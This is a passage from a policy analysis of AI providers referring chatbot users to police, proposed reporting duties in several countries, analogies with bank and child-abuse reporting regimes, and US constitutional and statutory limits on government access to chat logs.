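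Christakis compares these shootings with an armed police call-out in Strasbourg. The call-out illustrates the opposite risk, that a company's reading of a conversation can bring armed officers to somebody's door. Police have to prepare for a real threat, so the use of armed officers does not make the call-out a false alarm, but it does show how much harm a mistaken referral could do. Newman (2026), in *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets*, cites a French weapons raid and the Canadian shooting as reasons people have begun to debate legal protection for chatbot conversations.

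Two referrals by Anthropic show how hard it can be to tell, even afterwards, whether a referral was a false positive. In August 2026 a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. He later said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) does not argue that the company should have stayed quiet in either case, and it is hard to disagree. Both referrals could still turn out to be false positives in the strict sense, because perhaps neither person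 intended to shoot anyone.

### Current thresholds and counts

OpenAI's published threshold is still an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but the company applies it with the looser criteria. Brinsa found no published threshold for Anthropic, whose policies state what the company may disclose but not who decides, how quickly or by what test.

The only substantial count of referrals comes from OpenAI, which made more than 200 to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even on that older figure OpenAI referred roughly one user in four million. Such a low rate suggests a high threshold for referral, but it could also mean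 that the monitoring misses most of the people it should catch.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so the referral that led to his arrest cannot be one of the 200. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his questions without ChatGPT's answers.

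OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. These reports may provide better figures, but the company has not committed to including referral counts by country. Without data on what the referrals led to, an increase could mean either that the company is catching more attackers or that it has become more cautious and refers users more readily.

### Reports about models and reports about users

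Several laws and bills that politicians present as AI reporting duties would not have required anyone to tell the police about Van Rootselaar, because they cover problems with the model, such as a broken safeguard, stolen parameters or a dangerous capability. A report about a user is a warning that a particular person may be about to hurt someone. Some events call for both kinds of report, as when a user gets past the safeguards and obtains instructions for a weapon. An AI regulator then needs to know how the safeguard failed and rarely needs the user's name, while the police need the name first.

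The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the US House on 25 June 2026, is about models. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious ones to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Seven days is a reasonable time to investigate a faulty safeguard, but it is far too long to wait before reporting a threat against a school.

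The EU's AI Act likewise requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (broadly the most powerful ones) to report serious incidents. The Act defines these by harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so the reports can help prevent a repetition but rarely the event itself. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty to warn. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty applies to chatbots, because legislators wrote it for services that store what users post.

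China has the broadest duty to report users. Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers that find a user engaging in illegal activity to restrict or end the service, keep the records and report to the authorities. The duty covers any illegal activity, which in China includes a good deal of political speech. A democracy that copied this duty would need to limit it to a much narrower list of crimes and stop later governments from lengthening the list.

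| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | User data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child abuse law (in force) | Apparent child sexual abuse material that a provider knows about | National clearing house; as soon as reasonably possible | Can include identity and content |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 (in force; reach over chatbots disputed) | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Police or judicial authorities; promptly | All relevant information available |
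| China's interim measures, Article 14 (in force) | A user's illegal activity | Competent authorities; no fixed deadline | Provider must keep the records |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; without undue delay | Concerns the incident, not the user |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US bill) | Dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | Commerce Department; seven days | Concerns the model, not the user |
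| Bill C-34 (Canadian bill) | None; periodic disclosure of referral practice | Digital Safety Commission; regulations will set the period | Personal information prohibited |

The Florida attorney general's proposal does not belong in the table because it deals with companies' liability for crimes their chatbots take part in. It would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring. This could still lead to more referrals, since a company that might have to pay victims has a reason to call the police early.

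### Canada's bill

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, came four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited when he defended the bill in committee. But its chatbot provisions contain no duty to notify the police. Under section 51 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot must interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, then direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Violent scenarios like those OpenAI flagged in June 2025 might not count as an expressed intention.

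The bill requires each operator to disclose to a new Digital Safety Commission its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about users who may kill or seriously injure someone. A company with no criteria would apparently comply by saying so. Each operator must also state how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version omits the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, fines for breaking the new law could reach 5% of an operator's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

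This is a modest response to eight deaths, but the bill would produce the information that is missing now. It may also allow a regulation requiring notification, since section 52 lets the government prescribe further measures for dealing with users who express an intention to kill. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. A duty to hand conversations to the police is too important to create by regulation.

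Some critics expect the disclosure rule to work as a reporting duty in practice. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will read the rule as encouragement to send sensitive chats to the police, who would otherwise need a judge's permission to see them. That could happen, especially if newspapers treat a low number of referrals as negligence. Publishing how many referrals proved useful would offer some protection, but the bill only requires information about the company's side. Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) had already opposed applying online harms law to chatbots at all. In early December, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected changes.

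### Suspicious activity reports by banks

Banks have had a duty to report their customers for decades. A US bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts, and it may not tell the customer. The reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, which lets investigators search them. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

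The best-known figures on cost and use are old and come from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks. It surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts, filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports and spent about $2.4 billion complying with money-laundering and sanctions rules. Some banks recorded how many of their reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, and the median among them was 4%. If that rate held for all 19, they reviewed roughly 600 alerts for every report that led to an inquiry.

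Investigators can search the database of reports without calling the bank, so the number of follow-up inquiries understates how much they use the reports. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority say that in more than 80% of the cases they recommended for prosecution in recent years, the main suspect already appeared in some filing under the same law, including routine reports of large cash transactions. So a filing that nobody reads on arrival may still be useful years later, once the police have a suspect.

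The usefulness of bank reports to later investigations would be a poor reason to copy the system for chatbots. To prevent a shooting, somebody has to read the report within hours. A database that investigators consult afterwards would not help the victims, and it would hold intimate conversations of people who had never committed a crime. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) draws on bank reporting as a precedent but accepts that conversations with AI can expose thoughts and relationships that bank records do not.

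Penalties for failing to report encourage over-reporting. A bank that misses a money launderer risks a large fine, while one that files a needless report usually pays only for the paperwork, and the law protects it from lawsuits by the customer. Banks therefore file defensively and document their reasons whenever they decide not to file. FinCEN tried to ease this in October 2025 by telling banks the rules do not require such documentation. An AI company facing fines for missed attackers would have the same reasons to over-report, and armed police might visit the people it reported.

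### Reports of child sexual abuse material

AI providers already report child sexual abuse material on a large scale. In the US, they report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. A report can include the material itself and information about the user and the victim. The centre received 20.5 million reports from all services in 2024.

OpenAI's 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 work out at more than 300 times its later quarterly rate of police referrals. The comparison exaggerates the difference in the number of people reported, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image and counts supplements separately. But it gives an idea of how much more a company might report when the law removes most of its discretion.

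Police struggle with the volume of reports. A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study, based on interviews with investigators and company staff, found that many reports lacked the information needed to act. Officers often could not tell which of two similar reports concerned a child in current danger. Some reports were about memes that users had shared in outrage or as a bad joke. One estimate from the study was that 5 to 8% of reports lead to an arrest. This is a poor yield for police, but a system that stops the abuse of even a small share of the children concerned may well be worth keeping.

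Mistaken reports harm the people reported even when police clear them. In 2021, Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

A duty to report planned violence would probably produce a larger share of mistaken reports than the regime for matched abuse images. A known abuse image is illegal whoever holds it, and hash matching can recognise a copy, whereas a conversation about shooting people is usually legal and its importance depends on what the writer will do next.

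The child abuse law also does not require companies to look for abuse material. De Mello Barreto warns that a duty limited to reporting may discourage them from looking, because they only have to report what they find. Meta reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but cannot see them in encrypted WhatsApp messages. AI conversations may also become unreadable to providers. Christakis describes a WhatsApp mode, which Meta launched in May 2026, in which the company cannot read what users say to its AI. A harsh reporting duty would give other providers another reason to build something similar.

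### The dispute over a duty to warn

Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team who now runs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wants chatbot companies to file suspicious activity reports as banks do. He told the New York Times that police, rather than company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He also thinks companies have a conflict of interest in deciding what to report, because a report about a user planning a massacre might reveal that the chatbot had supplied useful scenarios. The Brazilian lawyer's complaint about the missing answers makes this worry more plausible, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving them out.

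Marple also thinks a chatbot conversation is easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more context. He acknowledges that some convincing threats come from fiction writers, people with fantasies or researchers testing the chatbot.

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, agrees that companies have an ethical obligation to act on threats but opposes a legal duty. He fears that companies acting at law enforcement's direction would become agents of the state, and that courts could then treat their monitoring as unconstitutional searches. De Mello Barreto notes that US appeals courts have accepted the child abuse law because it does not require companies to search. Zadig's objection is therefore much stronger against a law that forces companies to monitor than against one that only requires them to report.

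Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, expects more reports to overwhelm the police unless the reports are timely, relevant and actionable. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could pass a reporting law, but in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) she calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". Owen and Hayes, who want Canadian online harms law to cover chatbots, also oppose simply ordering companies to report to the police. OpenAI says a police visit can be distressing when there turns out to be no threat.

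The experience of banks and child protection supports German's concern, and a rough calculation shows why. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, or 800 a year. If a broad duty made it report one in 10,000 of its 800 million weekly users each year, it would make 80,000 reports. Zadig says that judging a threat properly means finding out where the person lives, what else they have posted and whether they have the means to carry it out. If that took eight hours per report, the police would need almost 400 full-time investigators for one company's users. Because attackers are so rare, most of those investigators would spend their time on harmless people.

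Marple's proposal would be more workable if it covered only cases that trained reviewers had already judged serious. The narrower proposal would also address what reportedly went wrong at OpenAI, where some employees wanted to call the police and leaders decided against it.

### What a narrow duty would need

The law could require a company to report a user once a trained reviewer concludes that the user poses a credible threat to someone's life, and executives could not overrule that decision. An automated flag alone would not trigger the duty. The duty would have to cover users who never state a date or target, because one limited to "imminent" attacks might have left Van Rootselaar unreported. A company could still evade the rule by telling reviewers to reach milder conclusions, so an inspector would need to sample the cases they closed.

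Speed matters more here than in any of the existing regimes. In the San Francisco case, the user wrote his threats on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at nine the following Tuesday morning, even though he had threatened its own staff. A deadline of a few hours after the reviewer's decision would be reasonable, with reviewers on duty at weekends. Reports should go to a national desk that can sort them and find the right local force. The report in the Brazilian case passed through the FBI and a foreign ministry, which may be unavoidable across borders but is a bad way to report an attack planned for the next day.

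The report should include the model's answers as well as the user's words, because a question can look very different alongside its answer. It should not include the rest of the account by default. Police who need more can ask a judge for it or use the existing emergency procedure.

Companies should be fined for concealing a reviewer's finding, but not for a reviewer's honest mistake. Otherwise, the duty will lead them to file reports defensively, as banks do. The national desk should also tell providers what became of their reports so that reviewers can learn which of their judgements were wrong.

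The support for even this narrow version comes mainly from cases of planned violence by individuals. It would suit biological weapons less well, because a reviewer reading an ambiguous grant application can seldom conclude that anyone's life is in danger. Disclosure of the kind Canada proposes should come before any duty to report, since it would show how many referrals companies make and on what grounds. If a duty follows, companies that monitor carefully will have more to report than those that don't. A government could close that gap by requiring companies to monitor, but in the US, Zadig's objection would apply most strongly to such a requirement.

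## Checking which demands US law allows

US officials who want data from usage logs, or want to make providers search their logs, must comply with both the Fourth Amendment and the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches and usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies can disclose about their customers' communications. Courts have only recently begun to consider how either law applies to chatbots. Foreign intelligence directives aimed at foreigners abroad follow different rules, and European law may add further limits.

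### Whether the Constitution protects a chat

Until recently, the government had a strong argument that people gave up constitutional protection for whatever they typed into a company's computer. The argument rests on the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the numbers a telephone user had dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out that a broad reading of the doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected, because people share information with technology companies whenever they use their products.

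*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) set a limit. Police investigating shop robberies had obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, even though they belonged to the phone companies. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about his life than a few cheques would, and that he could hardly have avoided creating them, since modern life requires a phone. The Court called its decision narrow. The Stanford scholar Riana Pfefferkorn notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that many lower courts then read it narrowly in cases about other kinds of digital surveillance.

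The next major case, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), began with a robbery at a Virginia credit union. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data about every phone in a certain area at a certain time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 devices near the credit union. The police then asked for more data and the account details for all 19. After Google objected, the police settled for further data on nine devices and the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

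In June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that this was a search. The government had argued that two hours of location data revealed too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. Justice Elena Kagan rejected both arguments, writing that the amount of data does not matter and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also described Location History as a personal journal, comparable to the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

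A chat log fits that description at least as well as a record of someone's movements does. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) calls chat logs the purest example of what Kagan had in mind, but warns lawyers against relying on *Chatrie* alone, because that case was about location. It suggests also citing *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the text of messages. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, notes that Kagan's remark about emails and documents is not yet law, because the case did not depend on it.

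Kagan wrote for five justices. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, would have asked whether the data was Chatrie's property. He thought it was, partly because Google's terms called it "your" information and let users edit, export or delete it. Chatbot users can usually delete their chats too, so his test might also protect those chats. In dissent, Samuel Alito wrote that the third-party doctrine still clearly covers a person's Google search history, although he feared that the majority's reasoning would eventually extend to it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), expects courts to protect material more readily the more it reveals and the more its users treat it as their own.

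Some courts have given users less protection. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. In January 2026, a judge in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI upheld an order to produce 20 million de-identified chat logs. According to an opinion article on Common Dreams, he reasoned that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government tapped, because the users had voluntarily disclosed their words to the company. Both rulings came before *Chatrie*, and the second concerned evidence in a civil lawsuit. But TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, identifies a weakness in Kagan's reasoning. Banks and telephones were also indispensable in the 1970s, so a judge who wanted to limit *Chatrie* could ask why chat logs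 deserve more protection than bank records.

As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. An official should nevertheless assume that they do and get a warrant for the text. The usual penalty for an illegal search is that prosecutors cannot use the evidence at trial, but courts often admit evidence that the police gathered in good faith, as the trial judge did in Chatrie's case. The penalty deters an agency even less if it wants only to prevent attacks and never expects to go to trial, which is one reason to limit its searches by statute as well.

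### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The Act covers companies that let people send and receive electronic communications and companies that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues that AI providers belong to at least one of these groups. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end, and they have treated typed search terms as its contents. By the same reasoning, prompts and answers are contents too. The federal government seems to agree, since an agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, but Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual template.

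This protection may have a gap. The part of the Act about storage and processing protects contents only if the provider has no authority to access them for other purposes, and a company that trains models on its users' chats may have that authority. Congress could close the gap with a short amendment that names AI services.

Where the Act applies, the government can obtain basic account details, such as a name and payment method, with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. More detailed records require a court order. The Act's text also lets the government obtain some stored content without a warrant, but *Warshak* held this unconstitutional, and large technology companies now generally insist on a warrant. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy that mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants together, but the FBI used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's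 Grok prompts.

The Act also generally forbids a provider from voluntarily giving the government the contents of a user's communications. The exception that matters most for referrals lets a provider disclose relevant content if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* uses almost the same test. The Constitution makes a similar allowance for emergencies. The Court said in *Chatrie* that its decision did not cast doubt on warrantless searches in a real emergency.

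The emergency exception suits a threat to attack a school, but it fits badly when a reviewer worries about a scientist's grant application, because the work might take years. The provider would then need another exception, such as the user's consent or the protection of its own rights and property. De Mello Barreto notes that companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies and that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. A cautious provider therefore has a reason to ban such a user and tell nobody. If Congress wants warnings about biological weapons, it should write an exception for them, limited to cases that a trained reviewer has examined.

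### When a provider's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those who act for it. If a provider searches its logs for its own reasons, finds a threat and calls the police, it needs no warrant, and the police can then look at what the provider has already seen without a warrant of their own. The Supreme Court applied this private-search rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could look again at what the employees had found, but they would have needed a warrant to search much further.

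In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of the four images attached to an email to a known child abuse image, and the company sent the email and all four images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. An analyst there opened the email and every image, which nobody at AOL had done. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, the court held that the centre was a government body, or at least the government's agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had. Appeals courts still disagree about whether officials can open a file that software has matched but no employee has viewed.

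This matters even more for chats, because a classifier is far less certain than a hash match. In the earlier example, more than 99 in 100 of the classifier's flags were wrong. If a provider forwards flagged chats that no employee has read, the police may need a warrant to open them, so human review has a legal purpose as well as a practical one. If a reviewer has read only one conversation, the police should start with that one and ask a judge for a warrant to see the rest of the account.

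A company's search counts as a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide this, many courts ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted or encouraged it, and whether the company meant to help the police or had purposes of its own. Encouragement can be enough without an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), some of the federal rules allowed railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol but did not require it. The Supreme Court treated even these optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. The Court upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure.

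Voluntary referrals pass this test most easily. Providers monitor users to protect their services and enforce their own rules, and would have reason to do so even if the police never asked. Referrals could fail the test if an agency gave a provider phrases to search for every night, or made a government contract conditional on such searches. Even sharing a list of suspicious addresses carries some risk, though it could greatly reduce false flags. The agency should leave the provider free to ignore the list and to decide for itself what to report.

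US law would probably also allow a duty to report what a provider happens to find. In *United States v. Rosenow*, which de Mello Barreto discusses, an appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remained free not to search. A duty to report users whom a trained reviewer has judged dangerous would fit this reasoning. Heavy fines for missing an attacker would weaken the defence, since a company facing them would hardly be free to stop searching.

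### A duty to search

The court in *Rosenow* relied on providers' freedom to choose whether to search. A law that required them to search would remove that freedom, so a court would probably treat every scan as a government search, without a judge having seen any reason to suspect the users.

The government could reply that preventing a catastrophe is a "special need" beyond ordinary policing. Courts sometimes allow searches without individual suspicion for such needs, as they did with the railway tests. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected this defence for a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police. A duty to search chats and report users for arrest looks similar, and would be harder to defend than a duty to block dangerous answers without reporting anyone to the police.

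Another possible defence is that an automated scan is not a search if it can reveal only wrongdoing. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument for drug-sniffing dogs. But a conversation about poison is not contraband, and a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong would mainly expose lawful conversations.

Supporters of mandatory monitoring can point to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records about customers and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto emphasises that the government could not directly access records kept under the Act without legal process, and that the requirements covered specific kinds of transaction and were clearly connected to law enforcement. Two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional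 questions. The Court removed much of the difficulty two years later in *Miller*, when it held that customers had no constitutional privacy in their bank records.

The banking precedent is a weak basis for searching chats because it relies on *Miller*. De Mello Barreto, writing before *Chatrie*, thought that blanket monitoring might be constitutionally suspect if courts applied *Carpenter* to AI. He thought the weakest part of users' case was that they chat voluntarily, but Kagan's opinion has since strengthened that part. *Shultz* better supports a more modest law requiring providers to keep certain logs for a fixed period and the government to get a warrant to read them.

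### The warrant for a ChatGPT user

In September 2025, authorities obtained the first publicly known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data. Homeland Security Investigations, a US law enforcement agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse material, and knew only his online name. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared two of his prompts, along with answers he had received. Both prompts were unrelated to the crime, and one asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek.

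The warrant identified the account by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date (18 April 2025) and two of ChatGPT's answers. It ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, IP addresses and other records for that month. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet. The authorities have since arrested a suspect, but the spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is hard to judge how much it helped.

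In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers this demand properly limited because the investigators had plenty of evidence connecting the person who wrote the prompts to the sites, and another account was very unlikely to contain the same prompt and the same long answers. She contrasts it with a demand to name everyone who had googled a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and somebody delivering pizza.

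Her main concern is that prosecutors might next look for a sympathetic judge to approve a broader demand, or seek people who had asked about protests or abortion. OpenAI requires requests to identify an account unambiguously, but it is unclear how it would apply this rule to a prompt that many people had typed. Google's experience is discouraging because, once it began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually moved Location History onto users' own devices, and says it can no longer answer such demands. An AI provider that needs central logs to catch misuse would find this harder to copy.

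Even the Sherlock Holmes warrant may have a legal weakness, because OpenAI presumably had to search many people's chats to find one account. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, an open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. The court objected partly because Google had to search its entire database to find a few phones. A judge who applied that reasoning to chats might reject a reverse prompt search even if the prompt was very unusual. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court left the validity of the warrant to the lower court, so it did not settle the matter.

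### A demand that sweeps in researchers and novelists

Suppose someone in a small city dies of ricin poisoning and the police have no suspect. They ask a judge to order a provider to name every US user who, in the previous six months, asked its model how ricin kills. The provider finds 2,000 matching accounts. They belong to toxicologists, nursing students, crime novelists and people who had just watched a television drama about a poisoner.

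If there is a 50% chance that the killer asked this provider's model that question, the police can say there is a fair probability that the log contains evidence. The government defended the *Chatrie* warrant similarly, arguing that Google probably had information that would help solve the crime. But the average account on the list has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being the killer's. A judge who asks whether the police have any reason to suspect each person they want to identify should refuse.

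The police could narrow the demand to accounts in the city whose users asked, in the two weeks before the death, about hiding ricin in the dish the victim had eaten. If three accounts matched, and the chance that one was the killer's had fallen to 40%, each account would have, on average, about a 13% chance of being the killer's. A judge might reasonably approve that demand, but should learn the number of matches before the police learn any names. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence in *Chatrie* supports this kind of check, because she objected that the police could choose which users to investigate further without going back to a magistrate.

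Free speech is another reason for caution. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), a case about Google searches, Colorado's supreme court required courts to examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude" because looking for information is a form of expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the point applies more strongly to chatbots, since a prompt is often a whole paragraph of someone's reasoning. A novelist's notes on how a character would commit murder are one example.

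The ricin investigators know that a crime has probably taken place. But an agency that wants the names of everyone who asks about ricin, in case one of them is planning a murder, has no particular crime to show a judge. Warrants therefore work well for following up a lead about a possible attacker, but they cannot authorize standing access to the chats of everyone in the country.

### How often governments ask

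Government requests are few but increasing quickly. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 71 for the second half of 2024. OpenAI received 309 in the second half of 2025, and the figures in its *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026 total 794, about 11 times as many as 18 months earlier.

| Requests to OpenAI | Account data without content | Content | Emergency | Total |
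|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts and other data from 307. It complied with 65% of requests for other account data, a lower rate than for content. Anthropic received two content requests in the same period. In its *Government Requests Report*, Anthropic promises to challenge overly broad requests and tell users about them, unless the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

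OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. In the first half of the year, it received an average of about 73 content requests a quarter. The police may therefore now learn about more dangerous users through OpenAI's own decisions than through warrants, and no judge reviews those decisions beforehand. OpenAI's three categories do not separate reverse prompt searches from orders for named accounts, so the public cannot tell whether reverse searches are becoming more common.

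Courts have so far supported ordinary warrants for known suspects. In June 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. The man had said the records would reveal his defence strategy, and he can still object to the use of particular items. According to *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, the government's position is that no legal privilege covers chatbot conversations like these, and at least one court has agreed, in a case about a defendant's chats with Claude.

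### Warrants or mandated monitoring

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that the government should need a warrant for any chat. People ask chatbots how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive partner, and might stop asking if they thought the state was reading. EFF wants companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish the number of bulk orders they receive. It says the Constitution already requires a warrant. After *Chatrie*, that is probably true for the text of chats, but EFF states it with more certainty than the case law supports.

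De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), accepts that the government should need legal process to read records. But he would consider making providers scan for a short list of catastrophic dangers, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. The law could forbid the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, require deletion after a fixed period and stop the police from using the results to pursue lesser crimes. An independent board would watch for expansion of the list of targets, and users could sue over improper access.

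These safeguards would prevent many abuses, but they would not solve the constitutional problem, because no judge would have approved a search of any particular person. EFF's rule leaves the detection of unknown attackers to whatever monitoring companies choose to do, because investigators cannot get a warrant for someone nobody suspects. It is still the better starting point for the US, because large providers already monitor, and the government can ask them to report serious findings without ordering them to look. LawAI's limits on deletion and use would be worth adding to a law on such reporting.

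### Buying data instead

An agency may be able to buy the data without a warrant or a monitoring law. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that US agencies think the *Carpenter* warrant requirement applies only when the government compels a company to produce records, so they buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to get. US Special Operations Command, for example, bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that included browsing histories and, in some cases, the contents of communications.

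The Stored Communications Act should generally stop AI providers from selling the text of chats to the government, but it does not cover everyone who might have a copy. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that browser extensions with about 8 million users had been collecting people's chatbot conversations and sharing them with a data broker. A broker that is not a communications provider could sell such conversations to an agency without review by a judge.

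Removing names offers limited protection. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews after researchers had removed identifying details. A long chat about somebody's job, illness and family would contain many details that such a system could use to identify them.

In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills are still pending. For now, a 2024 policy lets each intelligence agency largely decide which purchased data is sensitive. A law on access to usage logs should therefore also bar agencies from buying any chat they would need a warrant to demand.

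## Limiting what is handed over: the record of the SWIFT programme

Warrants work for people the police already suspect. A government that also wanted standing access to AI logs would need a different arrangement, and the US has had one for payment records since 2001. Under the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP), the private company SWIFT regularly sends the US Treasury large batches of payment messages. Treasury analysts then search them for terrorists' transactions without a court order for each person. European officials inspected the programme repeatedly between 2011 and 2022, and their reports show which of its limits held.

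### From secret orders to a treaty

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries messages between banks. If a woman in Lyon sends €2,000 to a man in Istanbul, her bank uses SWIFT to tell his bank whom to pay. The message normally gives both people's names and account numbers, the amount and the date. Banks all over the world use the network, so its records show a large share of cross-border payments.

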